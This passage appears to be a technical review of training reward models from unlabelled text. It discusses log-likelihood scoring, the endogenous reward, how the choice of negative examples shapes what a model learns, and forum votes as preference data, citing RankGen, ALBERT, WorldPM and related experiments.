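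The subtraction matters when a bland answer is compared with a specific one. Suppose "It depends on the situation" has a log-likelihood of −5 with or without the prompt, while a detailed answer has −12 with the prompt and −30 without it. Log-likelihood ranks the bland answer higher by 7 points, but PMI gives it 0 and the detailed answer 18. Log-likelihood also falls with every token added, so it tends to be higher for short answers. However, it handles the sloppy prompt from earlier better than PMI does. If 75% of the continuations are correct, the correct version's log-likelihood is higher by log 3, or 1.10.

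Reward training is worthwhile only if it does better than computing these scores with an existing model. In Li and colleagues' experiments it often did. Their 4-billion-parameter backbone scored 57.1% on Multimodal RewardBench when they used its log-likelihood directly, and 72.4% with a trained head. On VL-RewardBench, which they did not use to choose the layer, the score rose from 52.5% to 68.0%. But on simple questions about an image, log-likelihood did better, at 89.2% against 85.5% for the trained head. The heads were trained mainly on altered captions, so these results do not show what training on borrowed text alone would add.

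Another of their tests shows a weakness of log-likelihood. They edited true captions in ways that left them equally accurate, but log-likelihood scored the original wording higher 91% of the time. A score based only on accuracy should favour the original about half the time. The trained 2-billion-parameter head scored it higher 51% of the time, but the 8-billion-parameter head was biased in the other direction, scoring it higher only 29% of the time.

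### The endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim for log-likelihood in *Generalist Reward Models*. They argue that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward model, which they call the endogenous reward. (This team at Nanjing University is separate from the one that ran the caption experiments.) Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works backward from recorded behaviour to a reward that would explain it.

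They treat writing as a series of choices, where the state s is the text so far and the action a is the next token. Many different rewards could explain the same choices. The researchers therefore use a maximum-entropy version of the method, which assumes that an expert chooses better tokens more often but keeps some randomness:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(s, a′)/α)

Q(s, a) is the value of choosing token a now, counting all later rewards and a bonus for randomness, and α sets how random the choices are. Fitting Q to a corpus means making its tokens as probable as possible under this formula. Language model pretraining has the same goal, and the model computes next-token probabilities in the same way from its raw outputs, called logits. The logits are therefore a solution for Q.

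The reward for a single token is the value of choosing it minus the value of the position it leads to. With V(s) = α log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/α) as the value of a position, and s′ as the text after adding a, this gives

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

When the rewards for a whole response are added up, the V terms cancel between neighbouring tokens, apart from the very first:

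r(response) = α log π(response | prompt) + V(prompt)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt. For ranking answers, the endogenous reward is simply the log-likelihood.

Earlier work had already connected next-token training with inverse reinforcement learning. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) recast an inverse reinforcement learning method as ordinary next-token training with an extra term that links the values of successive steps, and used it for fine-tuning. Li, Xu and colleagues instead take the reward from an existing model with no further training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes pretraining as imitation of recorded behaviour, but argues that developers still need explicit reward models to go beyond imitation, for example to filter out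 poor answers.

Li, Xu and colleagues prove that the preferences derived from their reward are close to the true ones if the language model's probabilities are close to those of the people who wrote the text. But the proof assumes that these people were experts already writing optimally for the true reward, apart from some permitted randomness. In effect, this means assuming that real text is good text. The derivation works for any corpus, so a model trained only on conspiracy forums would have an endogenous reward for conspiracy theories. The researchers acknowledge that a model could reward itself for false or harmful text that matches patterns in its training data, and they suggest occasional corrections from people or rules.

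The bound in the proof is also very loose for long answers. It limits the error in the predicted preference probability to αHε/2, where H is the number of tokens and ε is the largest gap between the model's and human authors' log-probabilities for any token in any context. For a 1,000-token answer with α = 1, the bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only if ε is less than 0.002. Real models are unlikely to match human authors that closely on every token.

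A further theorem compares imitating text with reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward. A model that imitates text can make a small mistake, face an unfamiliar context and make more mistakes, so the bound on its shortfall grows with the square of the answer's length. After the reinforcement learning, the bound grows only in proportion to length. These are upper limits, so they do not guarantee that the trained policy is better in any particular case. The paper also shows that repeating the process brings no further gain, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward it would produce.

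The main test of the endogenous reward used RM-Bench, a benchmark in which a reward model chooses between two responses. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the scorer, the endogenous reward averaged 70.2%, against 70.1% for a Skywork reward model trained on labelled data and 64.6% for the best of three methods that prompted the same Qwen model to judge the responses. The endogenous reward was far ahead of the Skywork model on chat (84.7% against 69.5%) but behind on safety (91.2% against 95.7%), mathematics (56.7% against 60.6%) and code (53.2% against 54.5%). Its mathematics and code scores were not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Because the scorer was instruction-tuned, its good results on chat and safety may come more from that tuning than from raw web text.

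The researchers also changed the scorer's instructions. On a dataset of preferences from different professional fields, a prompt for academic preferences got 76.9% on academic examples and 52.6% on entertainment ones, while an entertainment prompt got 30.4% and 72.1%. They present this as a strength because developers can adjust the reward without retraining. The results also show how much the ranking depends on fit with the prompt.

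In their policy-training experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned from the endogenous reward of a frozen copy of itself. Its average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8, with the largest gain on Minerva, from 12.1 to 22.8. The researchers compared the result only with the original model, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on this particular reward. In the example they print, the original model drifts into Python code and nonsense, while the trained model gives a clear solution. Part of the improvement could therefore come from learning to keep working on the problem.

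The reward they used also differs from the one they derived. They multiplied each token's reward by a weight that shrinks by 5% with each token, reasoning that early tokens influence later ones. With these weights, the V terms no longer cancel, so the total is no longer the log-likelihood plus a constant. The first 50 tokens carry about 92% of the total weight, and the 300th token carries less than a millionth of the weight of the first. The reward for a 300-token solution therefore depends almost entirely on how it begins, and whether the final number is right has almost no direct effect.

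## How the choice of negatives changes what is learned

Scoring by log-likelihood uses no rejected text, but a reward model trained on pairs learns only from the differences between the real text and the rejected text, called the negative. If an easy difference such as topic, length or authorship is enough to tell them apart, the model may learn little else. Researchers have taken negatives from other documents, other parts of the same document, edited copies of the real text and language models, and each source allows a different shortcut.

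### Text from other documents

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned partly through next-sentence prediction. It had to decide whether the second of two text segments followed the first in the original or came from a different document, with each case making up half the examples. BERT's developers hoped this would help with tasks that involve two sentences, such as judging whether one implies the other. Later teams found the benefit unreliable and dropped the task.

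Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, the paper on a smaller successor to BERT, argued that the task was too easy. A segment from another document usually has a different topic, and topic is easier to detect than whether one passage leads to the next. They proposed sentence-order prediction instead, where the negative is the same two segments in reverse order. Both versions then contain the same words, so topic cannot help. They trained three otherwise identical models and tested each on both tasks (all figures are percentages):

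| Extra training task | Next-sentence accuracy | Sentence-order accuracy | Average on five other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 53.3 | 79.0 |
| Next sentence | 90.5 | 52.0 | 79.2 |
| Sentence order | 78.9 | 86.5 | 80.1 |

The model trained on next-sentence prediction did well on that task but was close to guessing on sentence order. It had apparently learned to detect a change of topic and almost nothing about how a passage continues. The model trained on sentence order transferred much better, scoring 78.9% on next-sentence prediction. The practical benefit of training on order was small, about one point on average. The largest gain was on RACE, a set of English reading exams from Chinese schools, where the score rose from 61.7 to 64.0.

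These models had only about 12 million parameters. A backbone with 3 billion parameters starts with a good representation of how text fits together, and reward training might base the score on that representation even when topic alone would separate the pairs. So the ALBERT result shows that the shortcut exists, but not that a large model will rely on topic alone.

RUBER, a 2017 method for scoring chatbot replies, used the same kind of negative. It trained a network to score the real reply to a message above a reply taken at random from other conversations. A random reply to "Where shall we eat tonight?" is usually about something else, so the network can do well by checking only relevance. It may then give a high score to a relevant reply that is rude or false.

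Fan and colleagues also borrow their negatives from other passages, although using only mathematical text removes the widest differences in topic. To test how many negatives the method needs, they varied the batch size. The figures are peak gains on RewardBench 2 in percentage points, with the 3-billion-parameter Llama backbone:

| Batch size | Negatives per prefix | Math | Safety | Other | Overall |
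|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 9.6 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 15 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| 32 | 31 | 16.1 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 7.7 |

Most of the overall improvement came between 8 and 16. Going from 16 to 32 raised the Math score by 5.4 points, or about ten questions, and lowered the Safety score by 2.9 points, or about thirteen questions.

More negatives do not make the task harder or more instructive here, because the loss averages the comparisons in each row, and the average over 31 randomly chosen negatives has the same expected value as the average over 7. The ideal score is therefore the same at every batch size. A larger batch makes each update less noisy and gets more comparisons out of the same text, but it also means fewer updates, about 224 at a batch size of 32 against 895 at a batch size of 8. The ablation is therefore better evidence about how to train on noisy pairs than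 about which negatives to use. With one run per batch size, some of the jump from 1.0 to 6.7 may be luck.

### Text from the same document

Taking the negative from the same document removes most of the topic cue. The ideal score still compares how often a text follows the prefix with how often it appears as a negative, but the second frequency now refers to this document and not to the whole corpus:

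s*(x, y) = log p(y | x) − log p(y | document) + a constant for each prompt

Suppose a passage is ten times as likely in a given document as in the corpus, and four times as likely right after its prefix as elsewhere in that document. With negatives from other documents, its ideal score is log 40, or 3.69, of which 2.30 comes from topic and 1.39 from continuity with the prefix. With negatives from the same document, the topic part cancels and the ideal score is only 1.39. Errors that an author makes throughout a document also cancel, because they appear in the negatives too, so these negatives don't teach the model accuracy.

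Krishna, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *RankGen*, tried this on a large scale. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter network to choose among continuations written by other language models. RankGen converts the prefix into one vector, p, and each continuation into another, c, and the score is the dot product of the two. In the version that uses only same-document negatives, each batch holds 1,536 prefixes and continuations from a single document, and the loss for prefix i is

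−log [ exp(p_i · c_i) / Σ_j exp(p_i · c_j) ]

The sum covers every continuation in the batch, including the real one. Here a bigger batch does make the task harder, because the real continuation has to score higher than all the others. A random guess would be right only once in 1,536 tries.

The two-vector design makes such large batches practical. Running 3,072 texts through the network once each gives about 2.4 million scores. Fan and colleagues' reward model reads the prefix and continuation together, so it would need 2.4 million runs. But RankGen has to compress each text before comparing them, which probably makes it worse at checking details, such as whether a solution uses the numbers given in the problem.

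RankGen trained on same-book negatives picked the real continuation over a random passage from the same book 99.1% of the time, compared with 94.5% for people. The task still has a shortcut, which is to choose the passage that shares more words with the prefix. This is right 79.4% of the time, probably because nearby pages tend to mention the same people and places. Log-likelihood under GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, is right only 72.9% of the time.

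Krishna and colleagues then used a trained RankGen model to pick negatives that were hard to tell from the real continuation. On Wikipedia, a RankGen model trained on four kinds of text scored 97.3% with random negatives and 77.2% with the selected ones, while people scored 91.0% and 90.5% respectively. The model's score was bound to drop somewhat, because a RankGen model had picked the negatives. But people found them no harder than random ones, so RankGen's near-perfect score on random negatives must have depended partly on cues that people don't need.

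Some negatives taken from the same document are also good continuations. The FineMath page about the height of a room ends with a list of ten similar exercises, and almost any of them could follow any other. If one exercise serves as the negative for another, the model is trained to prefer one over the other when neither is a better continuation.

Fan and colleagues think their batches contain some negatives from the same document, though they don't choose them deliberately, and they use this to explain the largest effect in their ablations. Their usual cuts often fall in the middle of a sentence. When they cut only between sentences, the overall gain fell from 7.7 points to 0.8, and the gain on Math from 16.1 to 4.6. They argue that keeping sentences whole forces the procedure to discard many spans, so the passages in a batch come from unrelated places and are easy to tell apart. With the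 usual cuts, they say, many passages in a batch are neighbouring pieces of the same text, which makes them harder negatives.

A few hard negatives could matter. Suppose a prefix has 31 negatives, of which 30 score 4 points below the real continuation, about the gap at which training settled, and one scores the same as the real continuation. Each easy negative has a weight of σ(−4), or 0.018, in the gradient, so the 30 together have a weight of 0.54. The hard negative has a weight of σ(0), or 0.5, so it influences the update almost as much as the other 30 combined.

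But this can happen only if neighbouring passages end up in the same batch. If the 7,160 chunks were shuffled, a prefix would share its batch of 32 with the chunk just before or after it less than 1% of the time. If the chunks stayed in order, neighbours would often share a batch, but they would come from the same page only when the page was long. The FineMath page that Fan and colleagues print has about 400 words, which would fill less than half of a 1,536-token chunk. Keeping the chunks in order would also give a batch of 8 a higher proportion of close neighbours than a batch of 32, and the batch of 8 did worst.

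Cutting text mid-sentence may even make the negatives easier to reject. If a prefix ends with "the floor of the room measures 24 feet by", the continuation should start with a number. A borrowed continuation that starts with "is perpendicular to the plane" is ungrammatical from the first word, so the model can reject it without using any mathematics. Krishna and colleagues cut their text at sentence boundaries to make the task depend less on such local patterns. If grammar is enough to identify the negatives, the large improvement in benchmark scores is surprising. One possible explanation is that even this simple cue trains the model to read the response in light of the prompt, which helps with real questions too.

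The two splitting methods also differ in other ways. The sentence-preserving version adds end-of-sequence markers, discards short blocks and allows prefixes and continuations to vary in length. Because it fills each block close to a fixed maximum, a long prefix tends to go with a short continuation, which gives the model a weak length cue. Any of these differences could have contributed to the poor result.

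Two experiments could separate the explanations. One would keep the mid-sentence cuts but delete about 20 tokens on each side, removing the grammatical cue without changing the mix of passages. The other would control whether negatives come from the same page or different pages, under both splitting methods. Until someone runs them, the explanation based on harder negatives is a conjecture, and the practical finding is only that this particular sentence-preserving procedure worked badly.

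### Edited copies

An edited negative is a copy of the real text with something changed, so it keeps the topic and most of the wording. FactCC, a 2019 system for checking summaries against their source articles, was trained on sentences altered by rule, for example by swapping a name or a number. Li and colleagues use a similar approach to train reward models for text about images.

Their backbone is Qwen3-VL, a family of vision-language models from Alibaba. The reward model takes the backbone's list of numbers for each caption token t at one middle layer, h_t, averages these lists and applies a linear head with weights w:

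s = w · (1/|y|) Σ_t h_t

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the caption. For the 2-billion-parameter backbone, w contains 2,048 numbers. The best layer was 4 below the top in that model, 6 below in the 4-billion-parameter model and 12 below in the two larger ones. In the 4-billion-parameter model, taking the score from that layer instead of the last raised accuracy from 57.5% to 63.3% on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench that the researchers call trainable: correctness, general preference, knowledge, mathematics and coding.

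The real captions come from PixMo, a public collection of image descriptions. In the main set of 15,000 pairs, half of the negatives change a single detail, such as a colour, number, size or position. For example, a red fence becomes a blue one. Another 15% change every such word, 17% replace the end of the caption with the end of another caption, and 10% reorder the sentences and drop about 30% of them. The remaining 8% are whole captions from other images. Because the edits are simple text operations, one processor core can create 22,000 pairs in ten seconds.

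Captions from other images are the visual equivalent of borrowed continuations. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the whole 2-billion-parameter backbone using only these captions as negatives. The model reached 99% accuracy at telling an image's own caption from another image's, but only 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench. The same model without reward training, scoring by log-likelihood, got 56.3%. The difference is about 19 of 4,711 pairs, too few to show that training did harm, but training clearly brought no benefit on the benchmark.

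Fine-tuning on edited captions gave a benchmark score of 58.2%, 2.3 points higher than fine-tuning on captions from other images. Much of that difference may come from response length. In the benchmark's safety and bias category, where these models' scores depend heavily on length, the model trained on edits scored 45.1% and the model trained on captions from other images scored 22.4%. If this category makes up a tenth of the benchmark, it accounts for the whole 2.3 points. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a model trained on captions from other images can rely on length, but weak evidence that a model learns more about quality from edits.

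Li and colleagues ran a similar test with generated images. They changed a detail in a prompt, such as a black motorcycle to a purple one, had an image generator draw both versions from the same random starting point, and treated the image from the original prompt as the chosen one. On the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, a head trained on these pairs agreed with the benchmark's labels 56.0% of the time. A head trained on images from unrelated prompts agreed 52.7% of the time, slightly less than the 53.2% expected from the balance of the labels alone. The 3.3-point gain is in the expected direction but modest, and with 1,000 benchmark pairs, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

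Making the edits harder to spot did not help. Li and colleagues trained heads on the same 21,521 captions with one edit in each, with three edits, or with every editable word changed (13.6 edits on average). Accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind rose from 82.0% with one edit to 99.6% with every editable word changed, but scores barely changed on Multimodal RewardBench (67.3% to 68.1%) and VL-RewardBench (70.9% to 70.7%). If difficulty alone made a negative useful, the single edits should have produced the best heads. This is another reason for caution about Fan and colleagues' explanation, although a frozen backbone with a small head may respond differently from a model whose weights are all trained.

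A model could also learn to spot edited captions without checking the image. Captions given another caption's ending are on average 18% shorter than the originals, and reordered ones are 31% shorter, so some can still be identified by length. Changing a single word keeps the length the same but can produce text that sounds wrong even without the picture. In one printed example, rings "standing upright" become rings "sitting upright". A changed colour can also contradict a later sentence in the same caption. Training a head with the images removed would show how much of the score comes from text alone.

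The kind of edit also affects what the model becomes good at, even when overall scores hardly change. Li and colleagues used CLIP, an older model that measures how well a text matches an image, to sort their pairs by how much the edit lowered the match. They trained one head on the quarter with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest. The two heads scored 60.3% and 59.7% on the trainable categories of Multimodal RewardBench. On VL-RewardBench, the first head was better at detecting hallucinations (78.4% against 72.0%), and the second was better at reasoning (63.4% against 56.8%).

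It is hard to say which property of the edits caused this. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and in 43% of all pairs the edit came later, so CLIP could not detect it. The two groups therefore differ in where the edit falls and in how visible it is. A single benchmark average would have hidden a difference of more than six points in two skills.

Li and colleagues also compared edited captions with labelled data. They trained heads on 15,000 edited captions and others on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a curated dataset in which the better of two answers about an image is labelled using AI feedback. All the heads used the 2-billion-parameter backbone. The last column leaves out the 326 benchmark items that overlap with RLAIF-V's training data.

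| Training pairs | What was trained | Held-out pairs of the same kind | Trainable categories | VL-RewardBench without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word and other word edits | Head only | 82.0% | 57.4% | 74.7% |
| RLAIF-V | Head only | 55.1% | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| RLAIF-V | Whole language backbone | 63.7% | 61.3% | 72.7% |

A head trained on the full mix of edits got 58.4% on the trainable categories, so edited captions beat the curated pairs by 3 to 4 points with the backbone frozen. When the backbone was trained, the curated pairs did better on those categories. On VL-RewardBench without the overlapping items, the word edits still led by 2 points, which is within the sampling error for 921 items.

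The first column of results may explain why. The small head was right on only 55.1% of RLAIF-V's own held-out pairs, barely better than guessing. The differences between good and bad answers in that dataset are apparently too varied for one weighted sum of frozen features to capture, while a wrong colour or number is easier to detect. The result is useful for training a small head on a frozen model, but it does not show that edited captions contain more information about quality than curated preferences. The edited captions were also longer, with 6.1 to 6.4 million response tokens in total against 2.6 million for RLAIF-V, and each setting was run only once.

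Methods such as FactCC learn to spot artificial errors, and an old worry is that this may not help with real ones. Li and colleagues tested this by collecting a group of 16 captions that a model had written for the same image and adding copies with planted errors. A language model wrote some of the errors and fixed rules produced the others. Every scorer they tried ranked a caption above its own altered copy at least 93% of the time. But the difference was only 0.3 to 1.1 times the standard deviation of scores among the captions in the group, so ordinary variation between captions could outweigh an error. The trained heads could not tell which of the 16 captions was the most truthful.

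Part of the reason may be that the training pairs don't include this kind of comparison. Each altered caption differs from its original in one or a few known ways, while two captions written separately differ in content, length and phrasing, and both may contain mistakes. The untrained log-likelihood score also passed the planted-error test, so passing it is even weaker evidence that a model has learned to judge truthfulness.

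### Machine-written text

A language model can write negatives that stay on topic, continue the prompt and contain the kinds of mistakes that models make. But if a person wrote every chosen text and a model wrote every rejected one, the reward model can learn to score texts by whether a machine wrote them, regardless of the quality of their content.

Krishna and colleagues used such negatives in some versions of RankGen. They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter language model on half of their training data and had it write one continuation for each prefix in the other half. The table compares three versions trained on books. The first two columns of results show how often each version preferred the real continuation in a book. The last column shows MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely a collection of generated text resembles human text. For this measure, RankGen chose the best of 20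 samples from each of several language models.

| Negatives in training | Against same-book text | Against machine-written text | MAUVE after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same book | 99.1% | 69.8% | 81.4 |
| Machine-written | 80.2% | 94.7% | 80.2 |
| Both | 99.1% | 92.0% | 82.6 |

Each version did best on the kind of comparison it was trained on. Training on both kinds of negative reduced accuracy only slightly on books but more on Wikipedia, where accuracy against machine-written text was 89.2% for the version trained only on machine-written negatives and 74.9% for the version trained on both.

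All three versions improved on ordinary sampling without selection, which had a MAUVE score of 77.3. The version trained only on machine-written negatives was the best at recognising machine text but not at choosing text. It barely beat picking the sample that shared the most words with the prefix, which scored 79.7. When matching quotations to passages of literary criticism, it ranked the right quotation first only 0.7% of the time, against 6.0% for the version trained on same-book passages.

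Human judgements of RankGen are consistent with the idea that these negatives mainly teach a model whether a continuation suits its prompt. English teachers and writers compared 200 pairs of continuations, one from ordinary sampling and one that RankGen had helped to choose piece by piece during generation. This version of RankGen was trained on both kinds of negative and four kinds of text. A majority of raters preferred the RankGen continuation in 74.5% of pairs. Of the explanations for preferring it, 81% mentioned how the text related to the prompt, most often its topic or how smoothly it continued. Only 8% mentioned better common sense, and the researchers note that the chosen texts still contained factual errors.

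In Li and colleagues' experiments, the authorship shortcut pushed accuracy far below chance. They trained a head to score a person's caption above one that a 2-billion-parameter model had written for the same image. The head got 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing would get 50%. It had learned to tell people from models, but models wrote both answers in each benchmark pair, and the answer it scored as more human was usually the worse one. Reversing all its choices would have given 64.0%, so the head had learned something related to quality but ranked answers in the wrong direction.

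Recognising machine text did less harm in RankGen because Krishna and colleagues wanted output that resembled human writing, and MAUVE measures that resemblance. The language models they used, from 2022 and earlier, also repeated themselves and became incoherent more often than current ones, so avoiding typical machine writing meant avoiding real faults. As models improve, the remaining differences between human and machine text are more likely to be stylistic, and a reward model that detects them will be less useful.

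Log-likelihood has the opposite bias, toward machine-written text. When Krishna and colleagues scored pairs of continuations by their probability under GPT-2 XL, the human continuation scored higher than the machine-written one only 26.5% of the time. The machine-written texts came from several language models that had sampled mostly high-probability words, while people more often choose words that a model rates as unlikely. Neither bias is much evidence of which text is more accurate.

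The bias goes away if the same author writes both texts, even if that author is a model. Li and colleagues used model-written captions as the chosen texts and edited copies of them as the negatives. A head trained on these pairs scored 68.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, about the same as the 68.2% from edited human captions. Pairing a model's correct answers with its own incorrect ones also keeps the author the same, but it requires a way to determine which answers are correct.

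## Votes, edits and posts as ready-made comparisons

On question-and-answer websites, several people answer the same question and readers vote for the answers they like. Two answers to one question make a natural preference pair. Both are on topic and written by people, so a reward model can't identify the better one by checking for a change of subject or machine-written style. An upvote is still a human preference, so training on votes removes only the need to commission labels.

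### Early work with votes and edits

In an early Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained preference models on such data after ordinary language-model pretraining and before fine-tuning on a small set of labelled preferences. They called this stage preference-model pre-training and built its comparison pairs from three public sources.

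The largest source was Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, which supplied 5.8 million pairs. Each answer got a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus one point if the person who asked the question accepted it. Two answers to the same question could form a pair if their scores differed. Rounding the logarithm removes many small differences between popular answers. For example, unaccepted answers with 5 and 10 upvotes both score 3, so they cannot form a pair.

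Reddit supplied 1.1 million pairs of comment threads. The two threads in each pair came from the same post and differed only in the last comment, and the thread whose last comment had more upvotes counted as the better one. The researchers used only forums that they believed had high-quality discussions.

The third source was Wikipedia's edit history, where editors often undo a change and give "suspected vandalism" as the reason. Treating the restored section as better than the vandalised one gave 1.4 million pairs. These resemble edited negatives, except that a vandal made the edit and another person rejected it. The pairs can teach a model to notice misleading or irrelevant insertions, but few of them compare two honest drafts.

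Askell and colleagues got better results by replacing each ranked pair with two new comparisons. If A had beaten B, A with the label "GOOD" had to score higher than A with the label "BAD", and B with "BAD" had to score higher than B with "GOOD". After fine-tuning on 500 labelled pairs, models trained this way were on average 5 percentage points more accurate than models trained on the original ranking. With 5,000 pairs, the advantage was 2 points.

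Their explanation was that a ranking learned from votes may conflict with the one the model has to learn later. They tested this by giving 676 symbols an arbitrary order and pre-training models on scrambled versions of it. Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, the models learned the correct order more slowly than a model without this pre-training.

They also had to keep training the model to predict the next token of the better text. Without this, preference-model pre-training helped when there were few labelled pairs, but with more pairs the model did worse than one that had skipped that stage. Askell and colleagues suspected that the model had learned trivial features such as length. Next-token training alone brought almost no benefit, so the gain came from combining the two.

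The full recipe reduced the number of labelled pairs needed on tests of summary quality, common sense and ethical judgement. With 500 labelled pairs, it clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters but did little for smaller ones. The gain was smaller with 5,000 pairs. All three sources helped, although they had little in common with the tests.

### WorldPM and the effect of scale

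In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba and Fudan University studied training on votes at a much larger scale. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The last two columns below come from PPE, the benchmark introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. All figures are percentages.

| Source of votes | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Chatbot users' preferences | Questions with checkable answers |
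|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 84.4 | 72.5 | 62.8 | 62.1 |
| Its mathematics site only | 83.3 | 75.0 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Reddit | 77.0 | 60.7 | 55.1 | 59.4 |
| Quora | 69.0 | 60.9 | 60.2 | 57.7 |

Stack Exchange did best on all four measures, and its mathematics site alone did about as well as the whole network. The researchers then collected about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, or 30 billion tokens, and made a single training pass over them with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. An answer's score was its upvotes minus its downvotes, with acceptance counting as one more upvote.

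On adversarial tests, the loss fell steadily with more data for all three models. These tests contain well-written answers that are wrong, incomplete or off topic. One of them uses good responses with factual errors inserted.

Larger models benefited more from additional training data on objective tests, which cover code, mathematics, knowledge and precise instructions. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on every test, and the smallest model improved on none. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two tests, but its loss rose on harder ones such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

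On subjective tests, more training data did not reduce any model's loss, and sometimes the loss rose. The preferences in these tests came from users of Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare chatbots), trained annotators and GPT-4.

Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason. Early in training, their model ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the chosen answer was the longer one, but only 57% when it was the shorter one. Length affected the model's predictions more than it affected the votes. With more training, accuracy rose on pairs where the shorter answer was chosen and stayed about the same on the others. A model that stops favouring long answers will score lower on a test whose annotators like them.

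To check this, they fitted a formula that predicts each test label from differences in reward score, length, lists, headings and bold text. After this adjustment for style, the largest model generally did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's labels, but more training data still brought no improvement. The adjustment made almost no difference on the trained annotators' labels, so style cannot explain the lack of progress there.

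The loss can rise without the rankings getting worse, because it also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a model agrees with 65% of the labels. If every score gap is 0.62, its loss is 0.65. If every gap grows to 2, the loss rises to 0.83 although no ranking has changed. This could explain some of the rising curves, but not the result after controlling for style, because the fitted formula also adjusts the scale of the scores.

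WorldPM was most useful as a starting point for training on labelled preferences, especially when these were scarce. The researchers fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter version on 7,000 labelled pairs and compared it with a model that had not been trained on forum data. Accuracy on PPE's mathematics questions was 77.2% with WorldPM and 69.9% without it. With 800,000 labelled pairs, the figures were 83.0% and 79.4%. On chatbot users' preferences, the gains were only 1.9 and 0.8 points, and safety results were mixed. The paper reports gains as relative percentages, so the mathematics gain with 7,000 pairs appears there as 10.3%.

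### What votes measure besides quality

A vote total depends on how many people saw an answer as well as on how good it is. An answer that 1,000 people read and 2% of them upvote gets 20 votes, while a better answer that 100 people read and 10% of them upvote gets only 10. Both Anthropic's method and WorldPM's would treat the first answer as better.

Early popularity makes this worse. Stack Exchange normally sorts answers by votes, so an answer that gets a few votes early moves to the top, where more people read it. Readers can also see its vote total and may follow the majority. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) explains that these two effects are hard to separate because an answer's votes determine its position.

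Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, tried to separate them by modelling each vote in the order it arrived. In their model, the probability that a vote is positive is

P(upvote) = σ(q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D))

Here q is the quality of the answer, R the share of earlier votes that were positive, L its relative length and D its position on the page. The weights λ, ν and β measure how strongly R, L and D affect voters. If β were 2 and the other terms were zero, an answer would have a 73% chance of an upvote in first place and 58% in fifth. The researchers fit the weights to past votes, then estimate how people would have voted if every answer had been at the top with equal numbers of earlier positive and negative votes.

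They fitted the model to the 120 largest Stack Exchange communities and found that the biases differ between them, so a single correction would not suit every site. Voters on mathematical sites tend to agree more with earlier votes than voters on politics and philosophy sites do, but are less drawn to trending answers. The true quality of real answers is unknown, so the researchers checked their new rankings against judgements by GPT-4o, which has biases of its own.

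The asker's acceptance of an answer is also a noisy signal of quality. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), a study of five years of activity on 250 Stack Exchange communities, found that voters and askers both rely on simple rules of thumb, especially when there are many answers, and that askers seemed to do so more. When there were many answers, voters were also more likely to vote for one after the asker had accepted it. Adding a point for acceptance can therefore count the asker's opinion twice.

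Reddit comments have a similar problem with time, because older comments have longer to collect votes. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains 385,000 pairs from 18 Reddit forums, counts a comment as preferred only if it was posted later than the other and still has the higher score (*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, 2026). *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that this rule is meant to avoid favouring older posts. But the rule also means that the chosen comment is always the newer one, so a model might learn to reward signs of lateness, such as a reference to what other people have already said.

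Training on pairs with a larger difference in votes had little effect on benchmark scores in a test by Wang, Lin and colleagues. They trained separate models on pairs that differed by 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and at least 11 votes, and the average score over five benchmarks stayed between 70.3% and 71.3%. A wide margin may reflect a popular question or an early lead as often as a clear difference in quality.

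They also tried to remove unreliable votes by discarding every pair in which an existing reward model scored the less popular answer higher. With Quora pairs, this raised the RewardBench score from 69.0% to 85.4%. With Stack Exchange pairs, the score rose only from 84.4% to 84.9%, perhaps because strict moderation there had already removed many poor answers.

The researchers nevertheless argue against such filtering because it replaces people's preferences with the filter's criteria. When they trained models on the discarded pairs alone, the models learned a consistent preference in the opposite direction, which random noise would not produce. The discarded votes may well express real preferences, but the models trained on them scored only 35% to 36% on PPE's questions with checkable answers, where guessing gets 50%.

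### Posts that nobody has compared

Most writing on the web has no votes that compare it with an alternative. *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such posts as reference answers in a method called PUGC.

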